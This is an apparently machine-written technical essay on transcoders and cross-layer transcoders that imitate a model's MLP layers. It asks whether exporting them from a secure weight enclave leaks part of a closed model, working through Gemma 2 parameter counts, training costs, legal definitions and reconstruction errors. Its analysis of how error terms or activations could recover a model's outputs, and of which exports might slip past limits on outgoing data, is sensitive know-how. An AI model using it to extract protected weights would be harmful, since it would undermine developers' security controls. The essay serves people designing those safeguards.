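# Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders as exportable replacements for a closed model's MLP layers

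## Transcoders, replacement models and the question of export

A transcoder is a neural network trained to imitate the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in one layer of a language model. It has more internal units than the MLP, but only a few of them are active on any given word, and a person can often say what a unit responds to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its outputs, use transcoders to analyze computations that are hard to read in the MLP itself. A transcoder set covers every MLP layer of a model.

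To train a transcoder, a researcher needs the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Developers of closed models keep these private, along with the weights, the learned numbers that define the model. According to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), no known closed model provides its internal states to outsiders. Weights are expensive to produce, which gives developers a commercial reason to guard them, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) adds national security and the risk of misuse.

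One way around this is to have researchers work where the weights are kept. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes "Weight Enclaves", isolated subnetworks that hold a model and every system that needs direct access to its weights. It lists mechanistic interpretability among the work that belongs inside, and it limits how much data can flow out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar arrangement, which combines protected hardware with an interface that exposes analytical signals and a controlled channel for any data that leaves. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has a design that lets auditors capture activations. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank has run an interpretability library inside such an enclave on GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, and that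 it ran about a third slower than without the hardware protection.

Simpler evaluations, in which outsiders only send prompts, have already happened. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two outside bodies testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing its weights. A pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used an open-source model as a stand-in, according to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took under two hours.

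Suppose a team with the deeper kind of access records activations inside the enclave, trains a transcoder for every MLP layer, and asks to export the transcoders. Are they a research result or a partial copy of the model?

Whether a transcoder set may be exported depends on how closely it imitates the MLPs and on what someone without the original weights could do with it. The usual rule doesn't settle the question. In the arrangement that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe, the auditor leaves with only the results of a computation that both sides agreed on. A transcoder set fits that description, and training does not copy the MLPs' weights into it, but it is trained to produce the same outputs as the MLPs.

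### Inside a transformer block

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream at the token's position: a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The model itself is a stack of blocks, and a standard block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the block as two additions, where $h$ is the residual stream on the way in:

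$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream's final value is the sum of the starting vectors and the outputs of every attention layer and MLP. A researcher can therefore replace one term of this sum without changing the model's other components, which is why it makes sense to talk about replacing only the MLPs.

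Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much each position reads from each earlier one. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, divide a head into a query-key half, which determines the positions it reads from, and an output-value half, which determines what information it takes from them. In their example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt." The query-key half matches the two occurrences of "Aunt" and directs the head to the word that followed the first, and the output-value half brings "Sally" forward. The head computes a new pattern for every prompt, but the learned weights it uses to compute the pattern stay fixed.

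The MLP layer transforms each position separately, without looking at the others. In its classic form it computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector into a much larger number of neurons, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), and $W_2$ maps the neurons back to the width of the residual stream. Many current models use more elaborate versions, with gates or several expert subnetworks, but the layer still takes in one vector per token and outputs one vector per token, which is all a transcoder needs. Models also normalise the residual stream as it enters a layer, dividing it by a measure of its own size. This denominator changes with the prompt.

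A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. So although neurons would be the natural units for explaining an MLP, researchers look for better ones.

### The per-layer transcoder

A sparse autoencoder encodes a vector of the model's activations using a small number of active units from a very large set, then tries to reconstruct the vector from them. This gives a readable description of what the model represents at one point in the network, but doesn't explain how the model computes what it represents at the next point.

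A transcoder has nearly the same construction and a different target. It takes the *input* of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's *output*, so it has to learn the step in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it with two equations:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

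Here $x$ is the MLP's input at one token, and each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, meaning one hidden unit of the transcoder. Feature $i$ has an encoder vector, row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and a decoder vector, column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature is active on this input. The transcoder multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activation and adds up the results. A transcoder is therefore an MLP with one hidden layer, wider and sparser than the MLP it replaces.

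Training minimises this loss over a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the real output and the prediction. The second adds up the activations, which penalizes every active feature, so training pushes most of them to exactly zero. The number $\lambda_1$ weights the second term against the first. Raising it makes the active features fewer and easier to read, but makes the imitation less accurate. People who train transcoders for interpretability deliberately give up some accuracy for more readable features.

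The MLP's weights affect this loss only through the MLP's outputs, so a researcher with a long enough record of inputs and outputs can train the transcoder without reading the weights. A process inside an enclave can therefore train a transcoder without direct access to the weights, but a bulk export of activations would let someone do the same training outside.

One reason to ask for a transcoder's weights, rather than a few diagrams of what the team found, is that the weights contain information that no single prompt reveals. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token equals the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is a fixed connection strength that anyone holding both transcoders can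 compute. This makes a set of transcoders useful to science, but it also makes the set look more like a piece of the model.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A model often carries the same information through many layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that a separate transcoder at each layer then tends to learn that information again, so a researcher gets several near-duplicate features for one computation. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) addresses this by letting a feature that reads at one layer help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

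Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the replacement method built on CLTs at Anthropic. At layer $\ell$ the encoder computes feature activations $a^\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$ that feeds the MLP:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it lies above a threshold, which training sets for each feature, and otherwise returns zero. Up to this point a CLT works much like a per-layer transcoder; *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training CLTs, sets the two side by side with the same encoding step. They part at the decoder. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over that layer and every earlier one:

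$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature at layer 3 of a 20-layer model has eighteen decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 20. This makes a CLT's files much larger than those of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

All layers train together, on the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction loss, the squared error added up over layers, where $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output:

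$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2$$

The other is a sparsity penalty over the $N$ features at each layer:

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

In this formula, $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function rises from zero and flattens out just below one, with tanh(3) at about 0.995 and tanh(6) barely higher. A clearly active feature therefore adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it is, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to produce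 the same output.

The reconstruction loss compares the CLT with the model at every layer, not only at the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues hope this keeps the CLT close to the model's own way of computing, though they acknowledge that the loss cannot guarantee it.

### One token's pass

An imaginary model, whose vectors have only two entries, is processing the last token of the prompt "The capital of France is". Before the token reaches the MLP of block 5, earlier layers have added to its residual stream, and attention has brought in information from the position of "France". We ignore normalisation and assume the MLP's input is (3, 1).

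A per-layer transcoder applies three features to this input. Feature A has encoder vector (1, 0) and bias −1, so its activation is 3 − 1 = 2. Feature B has encoder vector (0, 1) and bias −0.5, so its activation is 0.5. Feature C has encoder vector (−1, 1) and no bias, which gives −2, and ReLU sets that to zero. If A's decoder vector is (1, 0) and B's is (2, 4), the predicted output is 2 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 4) = (3, 2). Adding this to the residual stream gives (6, 3), which is the input to block 6.

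With a CLT, the features at layer 5 supply only part of the prediction for that layer. A layer 2 feature with activation 1.5 and a layer 5 decoder vector of (0.2, 0) adds (0.3, 0) to the predicted output at layer 5. The same feature may also contribute at layers 3, 4 and 6, and no later layer has to detect it again.

After the last block, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should have the highest probability.

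### Two kinds of replacement model

A replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder set's prediction. Attention still runs, computing its patterns from the modified residual stream. In the example above, suppose the transcoder predicts (3, 2) but the true MLP output is (3.2, 1.9). The residual stream then carries (6, 3) into block 6 instead of (6.2, 2.9), so the attention and transcoder there receive a slightly wrong vector. The transcoder was trained only on inputs from the intact model, so its training included no vectors with such errors. Errors can compound from layer to layer, and nothing in the replacement model corrects them.

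A local replacement model does correct them, for one prompt at a time. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds one for an image generator and sets out the bookkeeping in detail. The researcher first runs the original model once on the chosen prompt and stores its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and its true MLP outputs. The local replacement model then reuses the stored patterns and denominators and does not compute its own. At each MLP it adds an error term, the difference between the true output and the transcoder's prediction on that prompt:

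$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}, \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = y^{\ell}$$

In the toy example the error term is (0.2, −0.1). Adding it restores the residual stream to (6.2, 2.9). The same happens at every layer, so the final probabilities equal those of the original model apart from rounding.

This exact match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a transcoder that always predicted zero would produce it, since the error term would then contain the MLP's whole output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The stored quantities no longer apply when the prompt changes.

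Error terms for a new prompt require the original MLP outputs on that prompt, so a recipient cannot compute them. At most, the recipient could have the stored values for prompts that the team had already run. The replacement model, by contrast, can run without the original MLPs, although it still needs the attention weights and other parts that a transcoder set lacks. If an exported set works as a partial copy, it will do so through the replacement model, and a claim that some transcoder-based model "exactly matches" the original is not evidence that it will.

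Interpretability researchers want the replacement model mainly to test whether their features account for the original model's behaviour. The test is demanding because one serious mistake at any layer can spoil the output. They want the local replacement model for tracing causes. With attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, which a researcher can draw as a graph from the prompt to the answer.

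### Four measures

Reconstruction error measures how far a transcoder's predictions are from the MLP's true outputs. It is the squared error of the predictions divided by the variance of the true outputs. Suppose the output is a single number with the values 1, 3 and 5 on three tokens. The mean is 3, and the squared deviations from it add up to 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. If the transcoder predicts 2, 3 and 4, its squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the reconstruction error is 2/8, or 25%. A transcoder that ignored its input and always predicted the mean would have an error of 100%. Some papers call this quantity the fraction of variance unexplained.

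L0 is the average number of features active on a token. It is most informative alongside the reconstruction error, because allowing more active features usually lowers that error. L0 also depends on whether a paper counts the active features in one layer or across all layers.

The other two measures apply to the replacement model's final output. Top-1 agreement is the share of test tokens on which the replacement model and the original rank the same next token first: 7 matches on 10 tokens make 70%. KL divergence compares the full sets of probabilities. If the original gives token $t$ the probability $p_t$ and the replacement gives it $q_t$, then

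$$\text{KL} = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Identical probabilities give zero, and larger values mean a worse match.

Top-1 agreement and KL divergence can disagree. If the original model gives "Paris" and "Lyon" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a replacement that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has the same first choice, but its KL divergence is about 0.31. A replacement that gives them 0.45 and 0.55 gets the first choice wrong, but its KL divergence is only about 0.05. The published evidence on CLTs relies mainly on top-1 agreement, and Barez and colleagues caution that softer measures such as KL divergence may show a different pattern.

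## What a complete transcoder set contains and what it leaves out

Researchers have trained complete sets of transcoders and of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Because the model and the transcoders are public, we can count what a recipient of the transcoders would have, and what they would lack, if Google had kept the model closed.

### The parameters of the model

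*Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, shows that the model has 26 blocks and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers at each token. Its MLPs are gated, meaning they expand the input vector twice and multiply the two results entry by entry.

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{GELU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

GELU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Each MLP layer has 9,216 neurons, so each of its three matrices has 2,304 × 9,216 entries. An attention layer is smaller. It has eight heads that each work with vectors of 256 numbers, so the query and output matrices have 2,304 × 2,048 entries each. The key and value matrices have 2,304 × 1,024 entries each, because each pair of heads shares them.

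| Component | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 26 × 3 × 2,304 × 9,216 | 1,656,225,792 |
| Attention layers | 26 × 2 × 2,304 × (2,048 + 1,024) | 368,050,176 |
| Normalisation | 105 × 2,304 | 241,920 |
| Token embeddings | 256,128 × 2,304 | 590,118,912 |
| Whole model | | 2,614,636,800 |

The MLP, attention and normalisation rows add up to exactly the 2,024,517,888 non-embedding parameters listed in the Gemma Team's technical report. This match also clarifies the report's "feedforward dim" of 18,432, which must count the outputs of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ together. If it were the number of neurons, the MLPs alone would hold 3.3 billion parameters, more than the entire model.

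The MLPs that a transcoder set imitates therefore hold about 63% of the model's parameters, or 82% excluding the embeddings.

### The parameters of the transcoders

Take a per-layer set with 16,384 features in each transcoder. Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both 2,304 numbers long, which gives

$$26 \times 2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 1.96 \text{ billion}$$

This is about 19% more than the MLPs. Biases and thresholds add less than a million.

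The sizes of the released files fit this count. One transcoder has about 75.5 million parameters, which take up 302 MB at four bytes each. In Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, a public release of per-layer transcoders for this model, the layer 1 folder is 1.51 GB, five times that size, and the layer 24 folder is 2.72 GB, nine times that size. Each folder probably holds several transcoders of the same width.

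A CLT with the same number of features has the same encoders, at 0.98 billion parameters, but many more decoders. Features at layer 1 need a decoder matrix for each of the 26 layers, features at layer 2 need 25, and so on down to a single matrix for layer 26. That makes 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 decoder matrices where the per-layer set has 26:

$$351 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 13.25 \text{ billion}$$

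The CLT has about 14.2 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the ratio of decoder parameters in a CLT to those in a set of per-layer transcoders is about half the number of layers in the model. That would be 13 here, and the exact ratio is 13.5.

Open CLTs of this size exist. The page for *circuit-tracer*, a software library for drawing graphs of a model's features, lists two for Gemma 2 2B, one with 426,000 features and one with 2.5 million. The smaller count matches 16,384 features at each of the model's 26 layers (425,984 in total). Each feature in a CLT for this model has 33,408 parameters on average (one encoder vector and 13.5 decoder vectors), so the larger CLT has about 84 billion parameters, far more than the model it imitates.

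| Files | Parameters | Size at two bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B | 1.66 billion | 3.3 GB |
| Per-layer set, 16,384 features a layer | 1.96 billion | 3.9 GB |
| Whole model | 2.61 billion | 5.2 GB |
| CLT, 16,384 features a layer | 14.2 billion | 28.5 GB |
| CLT, 2.5 million features in all | about 84 billion | about 167 GB |

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper that presents the library, states that a model's transcoders are "often much larger than the model itself". The library keeps the decoders on disk and loads them onto the GPU only when needed.

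So an export can be larger than the model while leaving out more than a third of the model's parameters. Its size depends mostly on how many features the researcher chose to train. For Gemma 2 2B, a per-layer set has as many parameters as the MLPs at 13,824 features per layer, and a CLT reaches that count at about 1,900. Size also doesn't indicate accuracy. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* includes transcoders for a newer model in several widths and, at a given width, with different target values of L0. Two transcoders of the same width take up the same space whether they activate 15 features on a token or 100, although the second will usually imitate the MLP more closely. A security team that checks only whether outgoing files are smaller than the model might block an inaccurate set and let an accurate one through.

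Anyone who opens the files can tell from the shapes of the matrices how wide the residual stream is and how many MLP layers the closed model has, even if the developer hasn't published these figures. They can't tell how many neurons the layers have, because the researcher sets the number of transcoder features independently.

### What a recipient would still lack

A complete transcoder set for Gemma 2 2B leaves out about 0.96 billion parameters, or 37% of the model. The token embeddings are the largest part, at 0.59 billion. Gemma 2 uses the same embedding table to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final residual stream into scores for the next token. Without it, a recipient can't feed text into the transcoders or get text out of them.

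The attention weights are another 0.37 billion parameters, and only attention moves information between positions. The normalisation parameters are just 105 vectors of 2,304 numbers each, but they rescale the input and output of every attention layer and MLP.

A transcoder set also leaves out information that isn't stored in learned parameters. To run Gemma 2, a recipient would need the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They would also need to know that the attention layers alternate between a window of 4,096 tokens and a span of 8,192, and that the model caps its attention scores and final logits at set values. Google published these details, but a recipient of transcoders for a closed model might have to guess them.

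With only the transcoder files, a recipient can compute a predicted MLP output for any vector of the right length, but they don't know which vectors real text produces. This problem doesn't arise with the standard software, which is designed for users who have the original model. To build what Hanna and colleagues call a `ReplacementModel`, a user names an open model and a transcoder set, and the library loads both.

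### Why stored prompts don't help with new ones

A local replacement model works for a single prompt, and the quantities it stores are easy to count for Gemma 2 2B.

For a prompt of 100 tokens, the error terms are 26 × 100 × 2,304 numbers, or about 6 million. In each attention head, every position has one weight for itself and one for each earlier position, which makes 5,050 weights per head. With eight heads in each of 26 layers, the attention patterns contain about 1.05 million weights. The normalisation denominators add about 10,500 numbers. The total is about 7 million numbers, or 14 MB at two bytes each.

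A transcoder set does not contain what is needed to compute the error terms and attention patterns for a new prompt. The error terms require the original MLPs, and the attention patterns require the query and key weights, along with the residual stream that the original model would have had at each layer. Running a stored prompt forward with frozen attention patterns still requires the output-value weights, which determine what each head carries from one position to another, and the set does not contain those either.

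Error terms are also sensitive because someone who has them, along with the decoders and the feature activations for a prompt, can recover the model's real MLP outputs on that prompt exactly. A large collection of error terms therefore amounts to a large collection of the model's activations. An enclave that blocks bulk export of activations should also block bulk export of error terms, even when the researcher presents them as a by-product of interpretability work.

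### Exporting less than the whole set

A team may not need to take out every file. The options differ a good deal in what they allow a recipient to do.

| What leaves the enclave | What the recipient can compute | What the recipient cannot compute |
|---|---|---|
| All transcoder weights | Predicted outputs of every MLP, for any input vector; fixed connection strengths between features at the same token | Anything from text, without attention weights and embeddings from elsewhere |
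| Encoders only | Which features a given input vector activates | Any MLP output |
| Transcoders for some layers | Predicted outputs of those MLPs | A replacement model, since the remaining MLPs are missing |
| Feature activations on fixed prompts | Which features were active where, and which tend to occur together | Anything about a new prompt |
| Finished attribution graphs | The main steps from prompt to answer in the cases already traced | Anything about a new prompt; the encoder and decoder vectors |

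The full set is the only one of these that covers every MLP and supports open-ended research on the weights. It may also expose some of the original MLPs' structure, since *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that some transcoder features closely match single neurons.

Exporting only the encoders leaves out half of the parameters in a per-layer set and 93% of those in a CLT. This would suit a monitoring tool that runs alongside the original model and reports which features are active, because the original supplies the input vectors. For an outsider without those vectors, the encoders are mostly a list of the directions that the features respond to. An outsider with enough of the model's real MLP inputs and outputs could fit new decoders, but could also use that data to train a transcoder from scratch.

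Publishing transcoders for only some layers is already normal practice. For its 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Google provides a wide choice of transcoders at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model) and a smaller choice for every layer. It advises users to take the four-layer versions unless they are doing full circuit analysis. Much interpretability research could therefore use an export that leaves most MLPs uncovered. A CLT is harder to split by layer because its prediction at layer 20 adds up contributions from features at layers 1 to 20. A recipient who lacks the early features can't compute the later outputs properly.

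Feature activations are recorded on particular prompts, and even someone who has the encoders can learn little from them about the MLP's input vectors. Suppose 100 features are active at a layer on one token. A JumpReLU activation above its threshold equals the encoder's raw result, so each active feature gives one linear equation in the 2,304 entries of the input vector. A hundred equations leave most of the vector undetermined, although the inactive features narrow it down slightly because their raw results must lie below their thresholds. Someone who also has the decoders can compute the predicted MLP output on every recorded token. An enclave therefore has to consider exports of activations and decoders together, even if they happen at different times.

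Attribution graphs are the most limited form. Researchers draw them from a local replacement model, with an edge for each direct effect of one node on another. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs to about a tenth of the nodes, with about a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Each edge is a single number, a product of vectors that the graph does not include. Where the effect passes through attention, that number already includes the attention pattern.

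A closed model's developer could also generate graphs on request instead of releasing them as files. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, lets visitors request a graph for a new prompt on Gemma 2 2B from a browser, with no weights on their own computer. The same service for a closed model would let outsiders study new prompts, which a folder of finished graphs doesn't allow. The developer would keep the transcoders and could limit or record requests, but researchers couldn't search the weights themselves.

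### What it costs to train a set

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. This is about 210 hours on one H100 (a graphics processor common in AI datacentres) running at half its theoretical speed. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 hours.

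The first estimate can be checked from the parameter count. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Two million features with 33,408 parameters each come to about 67 billion parameters, so training on a billion tokens takes about 4.0 × 10²⁰ operations. By the same count, the larger CLT has about 400 billion parameters, over forty times as many as the 9B model.

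By the same approximation, this takes much less compute than pretraining the models. Google trained the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters outside the embeddings | 2.02 billion | 8.32 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Pretraining operations (approximate) | 2.4 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²³ |
| CLT training operations | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
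| CLT as a share of pretraining | 1.6% | 1.7% |

The true share is somewhat lower because both models learned to match the probabilities of a larger model, and the pretraining figures don't include the compute used to run that larger model.

Although training a CLT is inexpensive, an outsider couldn't do it without the developer, whose model has to supply the activations. Collecting them also takes little compute, given access to the model. Running Gemma 2 2B over a billion tokens takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, a little over 1% of the number needed to train the CLT.

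Storing the activations is harder. *CLT-Forge* describes a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer open model from Meta. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. The activations came to about 20 TB, which compression reduced to about 4 TB. The CLT has 65,536 features per layer and about 20 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it would fit in 41 GB, about a hundredth the size of the compressed activations. A limit on outgoing traffic could easily catch someone exporting the activations to train a CLT elsewhere, but still let the finished CLT through.

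The storage and compute required rise quickly with model size. According to Google DeepMind (2025), its Gemma Scope 2 release, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters with transcoders and sparse autoencoders, involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the accompanying technical paper, notes that memory and compute also grow with the number of layers a single transcoder has to cover. Google trained per-layer transcoders for every model in the family but CLTs only for the two smallest. Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model, using about 16 billion tokens for the largest. A well-funded laboratory can therefore train CLTs for a production model, but a visiting team with a few weeks in an enclave would more likely leave with a per-layer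 set.

### Whether the files count as model weights

Laws about model weights are generally written for the numbers inside the model that a company trained and runs. The clearest attempt to control their movement was the US Commerce Department's export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required licences for many exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

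Even under that rule, it would have been unclear whether a transcoder set was covered. If only the operations used to train the exported object count, the CLT for Gemma 2 9B falls below the threshold by a factor of more than ten thousand, and a CLT for a much larger model could fall below it too. If the operations used to train the original model count, a set trained on a frontier model might be covered, but so might many other things researchers compute from that model's activations.

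California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Training adjusts a transcoder's parameters, and they help turn inputs into outputs, but it is less clear whether they are in a frontier model. The plain reading, which seems the stronger one, is that they are not, because a transcoder is a separate network, trained afterwards, and the developer's product runs without it. A lawyer for the developer could answer that the set exists only to replace the MLPs, and that its parameters are part of a model as soon as someone runs it that way. The plain reading would also have an odd result, since a file with the original MLP weights would count as model weights but a file that did nearly the same job with different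 numbers would not.

The researcher's enclave access agreement can be more exact than either definition. Clauses that mention "model weights" or permit "research results" leave it unclear whether transcoders may be exported. It would be safer to list transcoder weights, feature activations, error terms and attribution graphs separately, and to require a new review when someone asks to combine an export with an earlier one.

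## How accurately transcoders reproduce individual MLP outputs

The simplest way to test a set of transcoders is to run the original model on ordinary text and measure how closely each transcoder reconstructs its MLP's output. Each transcoder receives the true input to its MLP, so errors can't accumulate across layers as they do when transcoders replace the MLPs. Per-layer errors are therefore the most favorable measure of a set intended as a copy.

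### Published reconstruction errors

Ameisen and colleagues measured CLTs on two Anthropic models. On an 18-layer research model, their largest CLT had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

The Haiku CLT's error was nearly double the other CLT's, even though it had three times as many features, used more than twice as many of them on each token and trained on about five times as much text (16 billion tokens against 3 billion). Haiku is the more capable model, and its features often represent richer abstractions, so its CLT probably has more to reproduce. That CLT also had to cover both fine-tuning data and pretraining text. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give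 no reason to expect the error to shrink as models grow. A CLT for a 2026 frontier model might need far more than 30 million features to match the accuracy of Haiku's.

On two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, *CLT-Forge* reports that CLTs trained with its library explain about 70–80% of the variance, an error of 20–30%. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an error of 15% for an open per-layer transcoder on Llama 3.2 1B.

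| Transcoder | Model | Features | Active on a token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT (Ameisen and colleagues) | 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 in all layers | about 11.5% |
| CLT (Ameisen and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 in all layers | 21.7% |
| CLT (*CLT-Forge*) | Llama 3.2 1B | 1.05 million | under 100 | about 20–30% |
| Per-layer transcoder (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | Llama 3.2 1B, one layer | 131,000 | 32 in that layer | 15% |

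The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. A CLT with 88 active features on a model with 17 MLP layers (the research model's first layer has no MLP) averages about five per layer. A per-layer set with 32 active features at each of Llama's 16 layers would use about 500 to describe a token, which makes a low error easier to reach.

The 15% error also depends on the activation function, which the transcoder's release does not state. The transcoder uses TopK, which keeps the largest activations (32 here) and sets the rest to zero. When Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the same weights with ReLU, which keeps every positive activation, the error rose to 99%, about as bad as always predicting the mean. Someone with the original model can find the right function by trying a few and comparing the results with the true outputs, but a recipient with only the transcoder's files cannot make that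 comparison. Even specialists can differ on which function a transcoder uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a set of transcoders for the Qwen 3 models as using ReLU, while Shabalin and Piotrowski list the same set as JumpReLU. That disagreement may not matter, since a JumpReLU with all its thresholds at zero is a ReLU.

### The open per-layer suites

The larger open suites cover models with up to 27 billion parameters. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined these suites on web text, at a layer two-thirds of the way through each model.

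| Suite | Models examined | Features per layer | L0 at that layer | Features active at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, lower L0 | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | 262,000 | 41–47 | 63–74% |
| Gemma Scope 2, higher L0 | Gemma 3, 1B and 4B | 262,000 | 148–154 | 76–81% |
| Qwen 3 transcoders | Qwen 3, 1.7B to 14B | 164,000 | 19–56 | 85–99% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 33,000 and 131,000 | 52–53 | 97–99% |

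A transcoder can use fewer features than its nominal width, as the last column shows. In the lower-L0 Gemma transcoders, between a quarter and slightly over a third of the features were never active on the sample. Some may respond to very rare text, but others are probably dead, meaning that no input activates them after training. Dead features take up space in an exported file without improving the transcoder's accuracy.

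Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these suites with a simple baseline, a pruned version of the original MLP. For each token, they kept only the 32 to 128 most active neurons, set the others to zero and passed the result through one fitted matrix. The transcoders had a lower reconstruction error than this pruned MLP, but adding a second fitted matrix to the baseline, applied directly to the layer's input, closed some or all of the gap. A dictionary of a quarter of a million features therefore improves on a few dozen of the MLP's own neurons, but by less than its size suggests.

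### The price of sparsity

The error arises mainly because a transcoder can use only a few features at a time. Each active feature adds about λ to the CLT loss, so training tends to activate a feature only where it lowers the squared error by more than λ.

Suppose an MLP's output on one token is the sum of five perpendicular vectors with squared lengths of 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3, and the dictionary has one feature for each. With λ at 10, only the first three features reduce the squared error by more than the penalty for using them, which leaves an error of 7 + 3 = 10 out of 100. Lowering λ to 5 adds the fourth feature and reduces the error to 3. Raising it to 20 leaves two features and an error of 25. The penalty removes the smallest contributions first, however large the dictionary is.

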